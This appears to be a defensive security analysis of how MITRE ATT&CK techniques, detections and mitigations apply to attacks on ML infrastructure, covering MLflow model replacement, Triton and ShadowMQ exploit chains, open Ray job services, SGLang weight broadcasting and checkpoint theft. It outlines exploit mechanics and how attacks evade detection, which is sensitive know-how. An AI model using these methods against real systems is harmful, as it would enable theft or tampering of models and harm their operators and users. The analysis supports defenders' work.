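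When an attacker overwrites a stored model, the right label depends on what the new model does and who loads it. This is partly by design, since ATT&CK sorts behaviour by the attacker's goal. But an analyst may find the overwritten file before knowing the goal. A scan may show that the file contains code, but altered weights reveal little about their purpose. Two careful analysts could then choose different techniques from the same evidence. If the model both runs code and gives wrong answers, they would need two labels.

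T1565.001 (Stored Data Manipulation) also covers both overwriting a model version and moving its name to another version, because the name is a database record and therefore stored data too. If an attacker overwrites version 7, the registry still shows it as "champion", so an investigator would have to compare the file with an older copy or a recorded hash. If the attacker moves the name instead, version 7's file is intact and the useful evidence is the change in the registry.

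ATT&CK doesn't have a label that fits the exploit itself well either. T1190 covers getting into a network, but a user of the bank's MLflow server may already be inside. Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) is probably the closest, since the missing check gives one user power over another's files. However, it is mostly used for attackers who gain higher rights on an operating system.

### Bugs in Triton and other inference servers

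In 2025 researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that an outsider could take over NVIDIA's Triton server by combining three flaws (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334). Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes the attack on the server's Python backend, which runs models written in Python and passes messages between its own processes through a region of shared memory. A very large request could cause an error message that revealed the region's private name.

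Triton also lets clients use shared memory instead of sending large inputs over the network. A client gives Triton the name of a memory region to read inputs from or write outputs to. Triton did not check whether the region belonged to the client. The attacker could use the leaked name to register the backend's private region, then send ordinary prediction requests that read and changed its contents. By corrupting data structures there, or forging messages between the backend's processes, the attacker could then run code. Wiz did not publish the details of that last step.

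Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released fixes on 4 August. They were among more than a dozen that NVIDIA patched in Triton that day, according to SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*. NVIDIA rates an attack on one of them as complex but needing no account, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025). Wiz reports no use of the chain by real attackers.

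T1190 describes this chain well on an Internet-facing server, and T1210 does so on an internal one. Some of the attacker's requests look legitimate, but they do harm only because Triton fails to check a name, and a patch stops them. Wiz warns that an intruder could steal models, intercept customers' data or alter the model's answers. Those would be separate steps with their own labels.

A different bug affected at least six serving frameworks. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces it to their use of ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs, with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Loading a pickle can run code, so loading one from an untrusted source is unsafe. The frameworks loaded pickles sent over unauthenticated ZeroMQ connections, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server.

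Oligo first found the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve. Developers had copied code from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, Modular replaced it with another data format, and NVIDIA added a check that messages came from a trusted sender. vLLM's developers changed the default to a newer engine that didn't have the flaw. When Oligo published its report, Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

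Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the Internet. It searched for a greeting that every program using ZeroMQ sends, so the total isn't a count of vulnerable model servers. Oligo says only that some clearly belonged to production inference servers. It describes demonstrations of the attack but no real victims.

T1190 again works well. MITRE's definition extends beyond websites to "any other system with Internet-accessible open sockets", which includes a ZeroMQ connection. The label doesn't show that six projects had the same bug, but ATT&CK isn't meant to record that. Defenders can use CVE numbers to find which products need a patch, though Oligo complains that some of the unpatched problems had none.

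### Loading a model through a management interface

An attacker may not need a bug if the server will load a model on request. NVIDIA's *Model Management* describes three modes for Triton. By default, Triton loads models at startup and ignores later changes. In "explicit" mode, clients can tell it to load or unload a model. In "poll" mode, it checks the model repository at intervals and loads whatever has changed. NVIDIA advises against polling in production because Triton might read a half-finished change.

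NVIDIA warns that both modes that allow changes can lead to arbitrary code execution, since a model can include code that Triton runs. In explicit mode, an attacker who can write to the repository and reach the management interface could add a model and ask Triton to load it. In poll mode, an attacker with write access to the repository could get a model loaded without contacting Triton. Customers may not notice an attempt to replace an existing model, because Triton switches to the new one without interrupting service and keeps running the old one if the new one fails to load.

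Other servers have similar functions. TorchServe, which serves PyTorch models, can load a model from a web address that a client supplies. In an example from PyTorch, the server rejects such a request because the operator has not enabled the function. If it were enabled, someone who could reach the interface for these requests could have the server load their model without write access to the company's own storage.

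These functions have no CVE number because they work as their developers intended. Without one, real attacks are harder to find in public records. NVIDIA's own warning makes the risk clear, but there appears to be no documented case of attackers using Triton's interface this way.

T1190 covers an open management interface only as a misconfiguration. External Remote Services (T1133) fits about as well, for the same reason as with Ray. Neither describes loading a model. If the model contains code that gives the attacker lasting access, Server Software Component (T1505) is a reasonable second label. It covers abuse of the features that let developers extend a server, and its best-known sub-technique is the web shell, a malicious page that runs commands. If the model contains no code but gives wrong answers, the second label should be T1565.001. In poll mode, T1190 may not apply, since the attacker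 could change a folder that Triton reads and never touch a public service. T1080 would then fit a model that contains code.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, published six flaws in SGLang on 30 July 2026, when no patches were available. One of them (CVE-2026-15976) is in a management function that replaces the weights of a running model. SGLang could load a pickle file from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the file could then run code. T1190 describes this software bug well.

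However, a patch that only stopped SGLang from reading pickles would still let the function load new weights. An attacker who could reach the function might load different weights in a format that cannot run code. The server would accept them as a normal update, and customers would get answers from the wrong model. An analyst could file both attacks under T1190, although the pickle attack involves taking over a computer and replacing the weights may change only the model's answers.

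### Copying a checkpoint

A company may keep several copies of the same checkpoint. A training job writes it to a disk in one of the GPU machines and copies it to a network drive that the whole team uses. Another program backs it up to cloud storage, and an engineer adds it to MLflow. The copies are identical, but ATT&CK has a different collection technique for each location:

- Data from Local System (T1005) covers the copy on the machine's own disk.
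- Data from Network Shared Drive (T1039) covers the copy on the team's drive.
- Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) covers the backup.
- Data from Information Repositories (T1213) covers the copy in MLflow, if the analyst treats MLflow as a shared repository like SharePoint or a code-hosting service.

Strom and colleagues' criteria justify separate techniques for the cloud backup and the network drive because their data sources and controls differ. An investigator would need the cloud provider's access logs for the backup and the file server's logs for the drive, and different permissions protect each.

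In practice, it can be unclear which label fits. Many training clusters mount cloud storage as an ordinary folder, so an intruder on a GPU machine could copy a checkpoint with a simple file command without knowing that the file was in the cloud. Analysts might label this T1005 (Data from Local System) because of the command, or T1530 (Data from Cloud Storage) because of the file's location. MLflow creates a similar problem when it fetches files for its users. The cloud logs show MLflow reading the file, and only MLflow's own records can show who requested it.

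A flaw in MLflow shows how a thief could use the registry to do this. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-69148*, a user could create a new version of their own model and name another user's private run as its source. MLflow checked that the file path was inside that run's folder, but not whether the user had permission to read the run. The user could then download any file in the folder through the new version. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-69148* lists 17 August 2026 as the flaw's publication date and 3.15.0 as the fixed version. An attacker needed an account, and no real attacks appear to have been publicly reported.

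An older flaw could have helped a thief choose a target. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2734* (2026) explains that in MLflow versions up to 3.9.0, any logged-in user could list every version of every registered model. T1213 is the best label for the theft that might follow. But an investigator would not learn from it that the thief had to create a model version first, which could be one of the clearest traces of the theft.

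An attacker can also take weights from a server without copying a file. Another of the SGLang flaws that CERT/CC published, CVE-2026-15978, left two functions open to anyone if the operator had not set an API key. An attacker could make the server broadcast its weights using NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs, and collect all of them. Wiz's *CVE-2026-15978* lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. At the end of July, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) recorded a proof of concept but no active exploitation.

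None of the four collection techniques fits this attack well. T1005 is the closest, because the server's memory is part of the local system, but the attacker doesn't search the machine or open a file. T1190 covers the unprotected functions, and Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048) could cover the transfer. Someone who read those three labels together would learn that data had left a public server by an unusual route, but not that the attacker had taken the model.

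None of the checkpoint labels identifies the stolen file as a model. This matters to the victim because a company cannot recall a stolen model the way it can replace a stolen password. The thief can run the model without paying for it, or study it in private for weaknesses that also affect the company's live service. A manager counting thefts of model weights would have to search at least four techniques and read every case.

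ATT&CK has no separate technique for stealing model checkpoints, just as it has none for medical records or aircraft designs, because its techniques usually don't specify what a stolen file contains. Exceptions include Email Collection (T1114) and a sub-technique of T1213 for code repositories, but email and source code usually sit in particular systems with their own logs and permissions, while checkpoints can be stored almost anywhere. An analyst can still note in the procedure example that the file held model weights. That is enough for someone reading about that case, but thefts recorded this way are hard to count across many cases.

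The table gives the best generic label for each attack, assuming the MLflow or inference server faces the Internet unless the row indicates otherwise.

| Attack | Best generic label | Rival labels | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow login bypass or path traversal | T1190 | T1210 on an internal server | Which MLflow function the attacker reached |
| Theft of cloud credentials through MLflow's webhooks | T1190, then T1552.005 | T1210 on an internal server | Very little |
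| Login with MLflow's default password | T1078.001 | T1190 | Very little |
| Replacement of a registered model with one that carries code | T1080 | T1525, T1195, T1565.001 | That the shared file was a model, and which version changed |
| Replacement of a registered model with altered weights | T1565.001 | T1195 | Whether the attacker overwrote a version or moved its name |
| Triton chain or ShadowMQ bug | T1190 | T1210 on an internal server | Very little about the entry step |
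| Loading a malicious model through an open management interface | T1190, then T1505 or T1565.001 | T1133, T1080 | That the server loaded the model as designed |
| Copying a checkpoint from storage | T1005, T1039, T1530 or T1213, by location | Another of the four, if storage systems overlap | That the file held model weights |
| Broadcasting weights from a running SGLang server | T1190, then T1048 | T1005 | That the data was a model, and that it came from memory |

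## Can the detections under T1190 tell an attack from normal ML work?

An analyst can correct a poor label after an attack, but poor detection guidance may mean that nobody notices the attack. T1190 is the best label for the entry step in most of the attacks above, so someone defending ML servers would probably start with its detection strategy, DET0080.

MITRE calls the approach "multi-signal correlation" in the title of DET0080. The defender gathers several weak signs and acts when they appear in sequence on one system. Any public web server gets strange requests, and most fail now and then for innocent reasons. But if a server gets a strange request, reports errors, starts a command shell and then connects to an unfamiliar address, someone has probably broken in.

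Three of the strategy's seven analytics cover the platforms on which companies usually run ML software:

- AN0220, for Linux, begins with suspicious requests in the access logs and a spike of server errors or of blocks by a web application firewall, a filter that rejects requests resembling known attacks. The web server, or an interpreter such as Python, then starts a shell or a download tool, or writes a web shell. Finally, the machine makes an outbound connection.
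- AN0222, for containers, begins with a suspicious request in the logs of the application or of the gateway in front of it. A process in the container then starts a shell or another command, and the container connects to the Internet or to the cloud provider's metadata service.
- AN0223, for cloud infrastructure, begins with exploit-like input or a spike of errors in the load balancer's logs. The machine then starts a shell or contacts the metadata service, and connects to external hosts that are new to it.

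MITRE sets no minimum number of signs for an alert. This hardly matters on a mail server, because a shell started by the mail software is suspicious by itself. On an ML system, a team may miss the attack if it waits for every sign, but it may get an alert for every piece of normal work if it reacts to any single one.

### The chain applied to three attacks

In the earlier example, a company let contractors use its Ray jobs service without authentication. A stranger then submits a job that downloads and runs a cryptocurrency miner.

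The attacker's request looks normal because it has the same address and format as the contractors' requests. The harmful command is in the body of the request, and ordinary access logs record only the address. Some attackers first request the server's version and its list of jobs, according to *CISA KEV Alert* (2026), a guide to attacks on Ray by the security company Security Arsenal. A version request is weak evidence of an attack, though, because Ray's own client also makes one before it submits anything.

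The request does not cause an error either. Ray accepts the job, replies with an identifier and then runs the command. If the code crashes later, Ray marks the job as failed in its job history, but the web request has already succeeded. The attackers in ShadowRay 2.0 corrected their code after failed jobs, and a defender watching for server errors would probably have seen none of those failures. A firewall that inspects request bodies might block a command containing a download tool, but it would block some contractors' jobs for the same reason.

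Ray runs the command in a job as a shell command, so an attacker's job produces the sequence that AN0220 describes, in which Python starts a shell. The contractors' jobs produce the same sequence, and many of them also run scripts that unpack data or call other programs.

Outbound connections are almost as common in legitimate jobs. A miner has to contact its operator's server or a mining pool, but Ray also downloads any Python packages a legitimate job lists, usually from a public package index, and training scripts often download datasets and models. AN0222 counts any connection to the Internet, so it would include all of this traffic. AN0223 is more useful because it counts only new hosts. It would catch most mining pools, but it would also flag the first use of every new data source.

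An attack that reads files from an MLflow server leaves different evidence. Suppose an attacker uses a path-traversal flaw to fetch a configuration file containing a database password. If the file path is in the URL, the access log will show the dots and slashes that lead out of the permitted folder, and a firewall may recognise them. If the path is in the request body, the access log will show nothing unusual. Attacks using the flaw that let users read one another's private runs (CVE-2026-69148) are even harder to spot, because the attacker requests a real run in the ordinary way.

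When an attacker reads a file through MLflow, a defender would clearly see at most one of AN0220's four signs. A successful read produces no error. Wrong guesses might, but servers usually answer them with codes in the 400s, for faulty requests, and AN0220 mentions only codes in the 500s, for server failures. The Windows analytic, AN0219, does count codes in the 400s. MLflow opens the file itself, so no shell or download tool starts. It returns the contents in its reply to the attacker's request, so there is no outbound connection to a new host.

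The chain works better for the webhook flaw that attackers used to steal cloud credentials from MLflow. That attack makes the server contact the metadata service, which both AN0222 and AN0223 mention. AN0223 lists this contact as an alternative to a shell, so the sequence can still match when no new process starts. But an MLflow server with cloud storage may contact the same service many times a day for its own credentials.

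The attack that Wiz demonstrated on NVIDIA's Triton is the closest to what MITRE describes. It starts with an unusually large request and an error message. The attacker's later requests look more ordinary, but corrupting memory often crashes a process, which could produce more errors. A careful attacker might cause only one or two errors, too few to count as a spike. If the attacker then connects to an unknown host or starts a shell, that should stand out, since a server that only answers prediction requests rarely needs a shell. An attacker could avoid both signs by running code inside the existing process, for example to alter the model's answers. Wiz did not publish enough of the final step to show what a defender would see.

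| Sign in the chain | Malicious Ray job | File read through MLflow | Memory corruption in Triton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious request | No, unless an unfamiliar sender counts | Yes, if the log shows a traversal path | Probably, because of its size |
| Errors or blocks | No | Few or none | Yes, but perhaps no spike |
| New shell or download tool | Yes, as in legitimate jobs | No | Yes, if the attacker starts one |
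| Outbound connection | Yes, as in many legitimate jobs | No | Yes, if the attacker's code makes one |

DET0080 therefore passes the detection test for memory corruption but not for the other two attacks. A team that followed AN0220 closely would look for errors that a malicious Ray job does not cause and for a process that a file read does not start. MITRE's analytics are short descriptions that a team can adapt, for instance by treating a job from an unknown address as a "suspicious request". But the team would have to draw on its own knowledge of Ray to do this, because MITRE's wording describes exploits and malformed input.

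An attack is easier to tell from normal work when the server is on the Internet by accident, as many of the Ray servers in the ShadowRay campaigns probably were. Nobody outside the company has any reason to submit jobs to such a server, so a single job from an outside address is strong evidence of an attack. But an operator who knew enough to set up an alert for this would probably have closed the port.

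### What an alert on every shell would cost

Suppose a company's engineers submit 5,000 jobs a day to its Ray clusters, or 150,000 in 30 days, and an attacker submits one job in the same period. Every job starts a shell, but the attacker's job also comes from an unfamiliar submitter and contacts an unapproved destination. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

| Condition for an alert | False alerts | Correct alerts | Precision |
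|---|---|---|---|
| The job starts a shell | 150,000 | 1 | 1 in 150,001 |
| The submitter is also unfamiliar (0.1% of legitimate jobs) | 150 | 1 | 1 in 151 |
| The destination is also unapproved (2% of the remaining legitimate jobs) | 3 | 1 | 1 in 4 |

Alerting on every shell would give the security team 5,000 cases a day. Requiring an unfamiliar submitter as well would cut this to about five a day, which a team could manage if each case took a few minutes. Also requiring an unapproved destination would cut it to about one a week. The shell condition doesn't contribute to this reduction, because every legitimate job starts a shell.

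The last row assumes that the two added conditions are independent among legitimate jobs, so an unfamiliar submitter's job is no more likely than anyone else's to contact an unapproved destination. That is probably too optimistic, because a job from a new employee or project could easily meet both conditions. If 20 percent of unfamiliar submitters' jobs contacted an unapproved destination, there would be 30 false alerts and the precision would fall to 1 in 31, which is still far better than alerting on every shell.

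The example also makes the attacker easy to catch. An attacker who stole a contractor's credentials would look like a familiar submitter, and one who kept the miner on a code-hosting site that the company uses might not need to contact an unapproved destination until the miner started work. Either could evade the combined alert, so a company might keep the alert on unfamiliar submitters and use the destination only to decide which cases to examine first.

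AN0223's condition on new external hosts is close to the example's condition on unapproved destinations. None of the three analytics checks who submitted the work, which was the more powerful condition in the example. Ray's shared token doesn't identify the submitter, so the company would need the sender's address or, better, a proxy that makes each person log in separately.

### Measuring coverage by technique

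Many security teams show their ATT&CK coverage on a heatmap, which marks a technique green once the team has detection rules for it. A company with rules built from DET0080 could colour T1190 green and still miss the stranger's Ray job. In 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense published a method for finding such gaps, along with two case studies of Windows detections.

The method starts with implementations, the term *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) uses for distinct ways of carrying out a technique. An implementation leaves out incidental details of a particular attack, such as a file name. To create a scheduled task on Windows, for example, an attacker can use PowerShell, edit the Registry, run `schtasks.exe` or supply a task definition in XML. Each leaves somewhat different evidence. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules can detect two, the team's coverage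 of that technique's implementations is 2/8, although the heatmap may show the technique as covered.

Feffer's team catalogued implementations of attack techniques from ATT&CK's entries and Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small tests that imitate attacks. They used a language model to break this material into steps, then linked the steps to the Windows log fields that record them. Their calculator reads detection rules in Sigma, a common format that security teams can convert for different products, and reports which implementations the rules can observe.

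It also scores each rule for robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the sign that the rule depends on. A rule that looks for a miner's file name is not very robust, because the attacker can rename the file. Precision here means how well the sign separates attacks from normal activity, which the invented example quantified. A rule can score well on one and badly on the other. An attacker can hardly submit a Ray job without starting a process, so an alert on new processes would be robust but very imprecise.

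The case studies of 144 Sigma analytics and of Volt Typhoon showed why labels alone are a poor measure. In the Volt Typhoon study, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense found high technique coverage, but also gaps in implementation coverage and weaknesses in robustness and precision.

Journalism on a larger set of rules supports the same conclusion. Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, reports on a study of 14,652 threat detections, which found that 47 percent needed fixing and that one in three relevant ATT&CK techniques had coverage gaps. A rule can need fixing for many reasons, so the 47 percent is not an estimate of how many attacks such rules would miss.

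If the three attacks above count as three implementations of T1190, rules based closely on DET0080 would cover one of them well, for a score of 1/3. A full catalogue would contain many more implementations, most of them ordinary software exploits that the chain may handle properly, so the overall score for T1190 could be much higher. But that higher score would not mean better coverage for a company whose main exposure is a Ray cluster.

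The Center's results do not measure how well anyone detects attacks on ML software. The field-level information in its calculator covers Windows Security events and Sysmon, Microsoft's tool for recording detailed system activity. Someone would have to add Ray's job records or MLflow's request logs before using the calculator to assess a rule that relies on them. The Center's reasoning about labels still applies to ML software. Technique coverage can mislead whenever one technique includes several kinds of behaviour with different evidence, and T1190 is one of the broadest in the catalogue.

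### When the attack and the normal work look the same

*Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025), from another of the Center's projects, deals more directly with the problem of the Ray job. It defines an ambiguous technique as one whose observable signs are not enough to determine intent. Its example is System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016), which both attackers and technicians use.

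Job submission fits this definition well, but T1190 as a whole does not. The technique also covers behaviour that is always malicious, such as corrupting Triton's memory, whereas submitting a job is malicious only when the wrong person does it. A single chain of signs is unlikely to suit both.

For ambiguous techniques, the Center recommends using context to judge intent. Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, extend this work to finding the smallest useful set of logs for a team to collect. A log source qualifies if it contains the details that separate malicious from benign activity, and if its accuracy, speed and resistance to evasion make it worth collecting.

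They then rank the sources on six measures. Fidelity, noise and timeliness describe the log itself, while robustness, coverage and context depend on what the team is trying to detect. Cost is a separate, optional measure because it varies so much between companies.

Ray's job history would do well on fidelity because it contains the exact command, and on noise because it has one record per job. A web access log would do worse on fidelity because it normally omits the command. But the job history is less robust than it looks, because Ray's jobs interface lets users delete the records of finished jobs. An intruder who can submit a job to an open cluster can therefore delete the evidence afterwards. A copy of the history on another system would preserve it.

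The Center's method might not lead a team to Ray's job history. Cunningham and Feffer began with the data listed on each technique's ATT&CK page, used a database to find matching log sources, and then checked public collections of detection rules to see what practitioners used. A team that followed these steps for T1190 would start with web requests, server errors, processes and network connections. It would find the job history only if somebody had already published a rule that used it.

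The 2026 release gives examples of wider goals that teams can choose logs for, such as detecting attacks that use scripting languages or control machines through legitimate services. Both are relevant to Ray, where attackers run Python and use public services to check for a response. The participating companies tested the scoring method, but Cunningham and Feffer ask other teams to try it and report how their false positives and missed detections change. The method is a sensible way to choose logs, but there is less evidence so far on how much it improves detection.

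### Rules written for a particular product

A detection engineer could reasonably object that nobody runs DET0080 as it stands. Engineers write rules for particular products and procedures and use the ATT&CK label mainly to categorize the result. On this view, a broad technique does no harm as long as someone writes a good rule for Ray.

Security Arsenal published three such rules in August 2026, a day after CISA listed Ray's browser flaw as exploited. All three are in Sigma format and marked experimental. One alerts when a Ray process starts a shell, Python, a download tool or one of a few other programs. Another detects job submissions by looking for web requests that send data to the path `/api/jobs`. The third looks for programs that contact a cloud metadata service, which may mean that someone is stealing credentials.

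The process rule has the weakness shown in the invented example. Ray starts Python processes to do its work, so the rule would raise high-severity alerts on a healthy cluster. Security Arsenal acknowledges that legitimate jobs often start other programs and advises teams to tune the rule against the commands they normally run. Without that tuning, the rule would be of little use to a busy ML team.

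The submission rule is more promising because it is tied to the jobs interface. According to its description, any submission from outside the approved management network should be treated as hostile, but the rule's conditions do not check where a request came from, so each team has to add a list of approved addresses. The metadata rule's title refers to Ray, but the rule would match Python or a common download tool contacting the metadata service on any Linux machine it covers, whether or not Ray was involved. Security Arsenal suggests checking which process and job made the connection.

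Even these product-specific rules can easily miss a variation of an attack. In the browser attack, a malicious web page submits the job from a developer's own computer. Security Arsenal's accompanying search for external requests excludes private network addresses, so it would miss a job submitted this way to an internal cluster. The submission rule could still find the request, but only if the cluster had suitable logs and the developer's machine was not on the list of approved addresses. If the target were a copy of Ray on the developer's laptop, the request might never pass through a system that keeps web logs.

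The objection is therefore partly right. Security Arsenal wrote rules for Ray without a new ATT&CK technique, and a better analytic under T1190 could have led other engineers to similar rules. But DET0080, which gives defenders useful methods for detecting exploits against web software, doesn't mention job submissions, the most useful record for Ray, so Security Arsenal had to know about Ray's jobs interface already.

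The labels can also make the heatmap misleading again. Security Arsenal tags its submission rule with T1190, so a company that installed the rule could mark the technique as covered without being any better at detecting attacks on MLflow, Triton or its mail server.

### Which records the rules need

A rule is useless if the log it searches lacks the right field. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, gives the example of an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes. The search ran normally but could never have found anything, because those logs do not contain hashes. A rule that looked for a miner's name in a Ray server's access log would often fail in the same way, because the name would be in the request body.

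For Ray, the main record is the job submission, with its command, time and outcome. The company also needs the sender's address or login from a proxy, and process and network records from both the head node and the workers. Security Arsenal advises sending the dashboard logs, submission records and system logs to a central store. Its checklist includes Ray's logs in the machine's temporary directory, but on a cloud cluster these may disappear with the cluster when the work ends. The company should measure GPU use on the machine itself, since a hidden miner may not appear on Ray's dashboard.

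MLflow needs request logs that identify the user, the function, the run and the file. With these logs, an analyst could see, for example, that a user created a model version from someone else's run and then downloaded its files, although neither step looks alarming by itself. The registry should also keep a history of new versions and of changes to aliases such as "champion".

On an inference server, requests to load a model, replace its weights or register shared memory are more useful for detecting attacks than ordinary prediction requests. A company that never changes models while the server is running could treat any such request as suspicious, but one that updates its models every hour would need to check each request against its release records. Crashes and restarts are useful evidence of memory corruption. If Triton polls the model repository for changes, a log of writes to the repository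 is essential.

Detecting checkpoint theft requires storage logs that show who read which files and how much data they read. The volume alone is weak evidence, since a restarting job also reads a lot of data. The scheduler's records can show whether a job was restarting at the time and whether the machines that read the files belonged to it. The attack that broadcasts weights from a running SGLang server would not appear in storage logs. To find it, a defender would need records of the management request and the unusually large transfer that followed.

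## Do the mitigations under T1190 name the right controls?

When an attack looks like normal work, it is usually easier to prevent than to detect. MITRE links eight mitigations to T1190, each with a sentence or two of advice:

- Application Isolation and Sandboxing (M1048): limit the processes and system features that an exploited application can reach.
- Exploit Protection (M1050): use a web application firewall to keep exploit traffic away from the application.
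- Filter Network Traffic (M1037): restrict outbound connections from public-facing servers.
- Limit Access to Resource Over Network (M1035): check that every public service is public on purpose, and restrict the others.
- Network Segmentation (M1030): separate public servers from the rest of the network.
- Privileged Account Management (M1026): give service accounts only the permissions they need.
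- Update Software (M1051): patch exposed applications regularly.
- Vulnerability Scanning (M1016): scan public systems regularly and patch critical flaws quickly.

The table compares this advice with four attacks. In the first, a stranger submits a job to a Ray service that requires no login. The second and third are the MLflow login bypass (CVE-2026-2652) and the memory corruption that Wiz demonstrated in Triton. In the fourth, an employee or an intruder inside the company copies a checkpoint from storage. T1190 does not cover that copying, but a company that plans its defences around how attackers get in might consider only these eight mitigations.

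| Mitigation | Open Ray jobs service | MLflow login bypass | Triton memory corruption | Copying of a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1048, isolation | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Helps against some intruders |
| M1050, firewall | No, unless it also blocks real jobs | Perhaps, with a rule for this flaw | Perhaps, by blocking very large requests | No |
| M1037, outbound filtering | Limits damage | Little effect | Limits damage | May keep the file from leaving |
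| M1035, network access | Stops it if the exposure is accidental | Stops outsiders if the server can be internal | Stops outsiders if the server can be internal | No |
| M1030, segmentation | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Helps against some intruders |
| M1026, least privilege | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Helps against some intruders |
| M1051, updates | No | Stops it | Stops it once a patch exists | No |
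| M1016, scanning | May miss it | Finds it once it has a CVE number | Finds it once it has a CVE number | No |

### Attacks that the advice would stop

Updating is the right control for the MLflow flaw, because the fix came out about five months before CrowdSec recorded the first attempted attack. A company that installed each new version within a month would have had the fix about four months before that attempt. One that waited for a scanner to report a CVE would still have had enough time to act, about two months.

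The same advice works for Triton, but NVIDIA didn't release its patch until 81 days after Wiz reported the flaws. Until then, an operator could only reduce exposure, for example by keeping Triton behind another service. There is no sign that attackers knew of the flaws then, but the delay is a good reason to list several mitigations.

For Ray, M1035 is the most useful mitigation. It matches the developers' instruction to run Ray on a controlled network, and it would have kept both ShadowRay campaigns out of any cluster whose owner had exposed it by mistake. It is also easy to apply, since it may only require closing a port.

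Isolation, segmentation, outbound filtering and least privilege do not keep an attacker out of any of the three servers. MITRE acknowledges that outbound filtering "may not prevent the initial exploitation". These measures can still make a large difference. In the first ShadowRay campaign, at least one cluster had a component with administrator rights over Kubernetes, and least privilege would have denied an intruder those rights. But the measures do little against a cryptocurrency miner that uses only the cluster's GPUs, because every job on the cluster needs GPU access.

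### An open service with no patch

M1035 does not help the company in the earlier example, which opens its Ray jobs service to contractors on purpose. Updating and scanning do not solve the problem either. Ray does not yet require a login everywhere, so the company could install each new release and still run an open cluster. Many scanners also skip the disputed CVE.

T1190 therefore fails the control test for this attack, since Ray's developers already offer a control that works.

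The failure comes partly from combining misconfigurations and software flaws in one technique. VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents, separates them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application* links the technique to one VERIS term for exploiting a misconfiguration and to several for exploiting flaws, such as path traversal and SQL injection. The distinction matters for controls because a vendor can patch a flaw, but only the owner can correct a setting. M1035 is the only T1190 mitigation that deals directly with a misconfiguration, and it covers only unintended exposure.

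### Controls that ATT&CK names under other techniques

Defenders are supposed to read the mitigations for every technique in an attack, so they may find a control under another technique even if T1190 omits it. Authentication is an example. MITRE ATT&CK's *Deploy Container* (2021) describes T1610, in which attackers start containers through Docker's interface or web applications such as the Kubernetes dashboard and Kubeflow, a platform for running ML work on Kubernetes. Its mitigations include "disabling unauthenticated access" to the Docker and Kubernetes interfaces and to web applications that manage containers, and limiting the dashboard to the users who need it.

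MITRE files the advice on unauthenticated access under M1035, which is also one of T1190's eight mitigations. But the M1035 advice differs between T1610 and T1190, and only the T1610 version would have protected the company with the contractors.

A login alone does not determine what each user may do. Ray's shared token does not do this, so the company would also need either individual logins through a proxy or a separate cluster for the contractors.

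ATT&CK also covers the approval of images, the packaged software from which containers start. Under T1610, MITRE recommends scanning images before deployment and blocking those that break the company's rules. In Kubernetes, an admission controller can do this after a user has logged in but before the container starts. This control is weaker for Ray than it sounds, because the user's code can arrive with the job, so a stranger could use an approved image and have it download a miner. ATT&CK notes that attackers already do this with harmless images. Approving the code itself would be stronger but hard to do on a research cluster where engineers submit thousands of experiments a day.

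The gap is narrower for signing. MITRE ATT&CK's *Code Signing* (2019) describes a mitigation (M1045) in which a system checks the digital signatures of "executables, scripts, and other code artifacts" before running them. MITRE links it to Implant Internal Image (T1525) and Server Software Component (T1505), so it covers a model packaged in a container image and probably covers a malicious Triton backend. MITRE does not link it to Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) or Taint Shared Content (T1080), the best labels for replacing a model in a registry.

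There is no technical barrier to signing models as well as programs, because a signature covers a file's hash, which changes if someone alters even a single weight. If the bank in the earlier example signed each approved model and its payment system checked the signature on loading, the system would reject an overwritten version 7 unless the attacker had the signing key. But the attacker could still move the name "champion" back to version 3, an old model that missed certain frauds, because its signature would still be valid. The bank would therefore also need a signed record of which version it had approved for production.

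File formats that cannot carry code would protect the machines that load a model, but they do not appear in the mitigations for T1190 or Deploy Container, or in the Code Signing entry. A company could, for example, refuse pickle files and accept only formats that hold numbers and their labels. This would stop a malicious model from taking over the payment system's server, but it would not protect against a model with altered weights.

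MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Loss Prevention* (M1057, 2021) is a mitigation for theft that T1190 does not list. It covers tools that inspect outbound traffic for sensitive content and restrict downloads from cloud storage. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense maps a similar control to Automated Collection (T1119) and Automated Exfiltration (T1020). MITRE's examples of sensitive content are financial records and personal data, which often contain recognisable patterns, such as card numbers. But model weights look like random numbers, and a thief can encrypt them first. Limiting how much data can leave is more promising, and people who design protection for model weights have worked out such limits in detail.

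### RAND's list of routes to the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 attack vectors, or ways someone could get closer to stealing a model's weights. They fall into nine categories and include exploiting unpatched software, bribing employees and armed break-ins. RAND, a US research organisation, drew on ATT&CK but chose not to organise the list around it, because the list had a different purpose and RAND wanted to spare readers outside cybersecurity the extra terminology.

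Someone designing this kind of protection needs to know every independent route to the weights, because closing one leaves the others open. A company can have excellent network security and still lose its model to an employee who takes a bribe. The designer also needs to know which attackers can use each route, because defending against a foreign intelligence agency costs far more than defending against an amateur.

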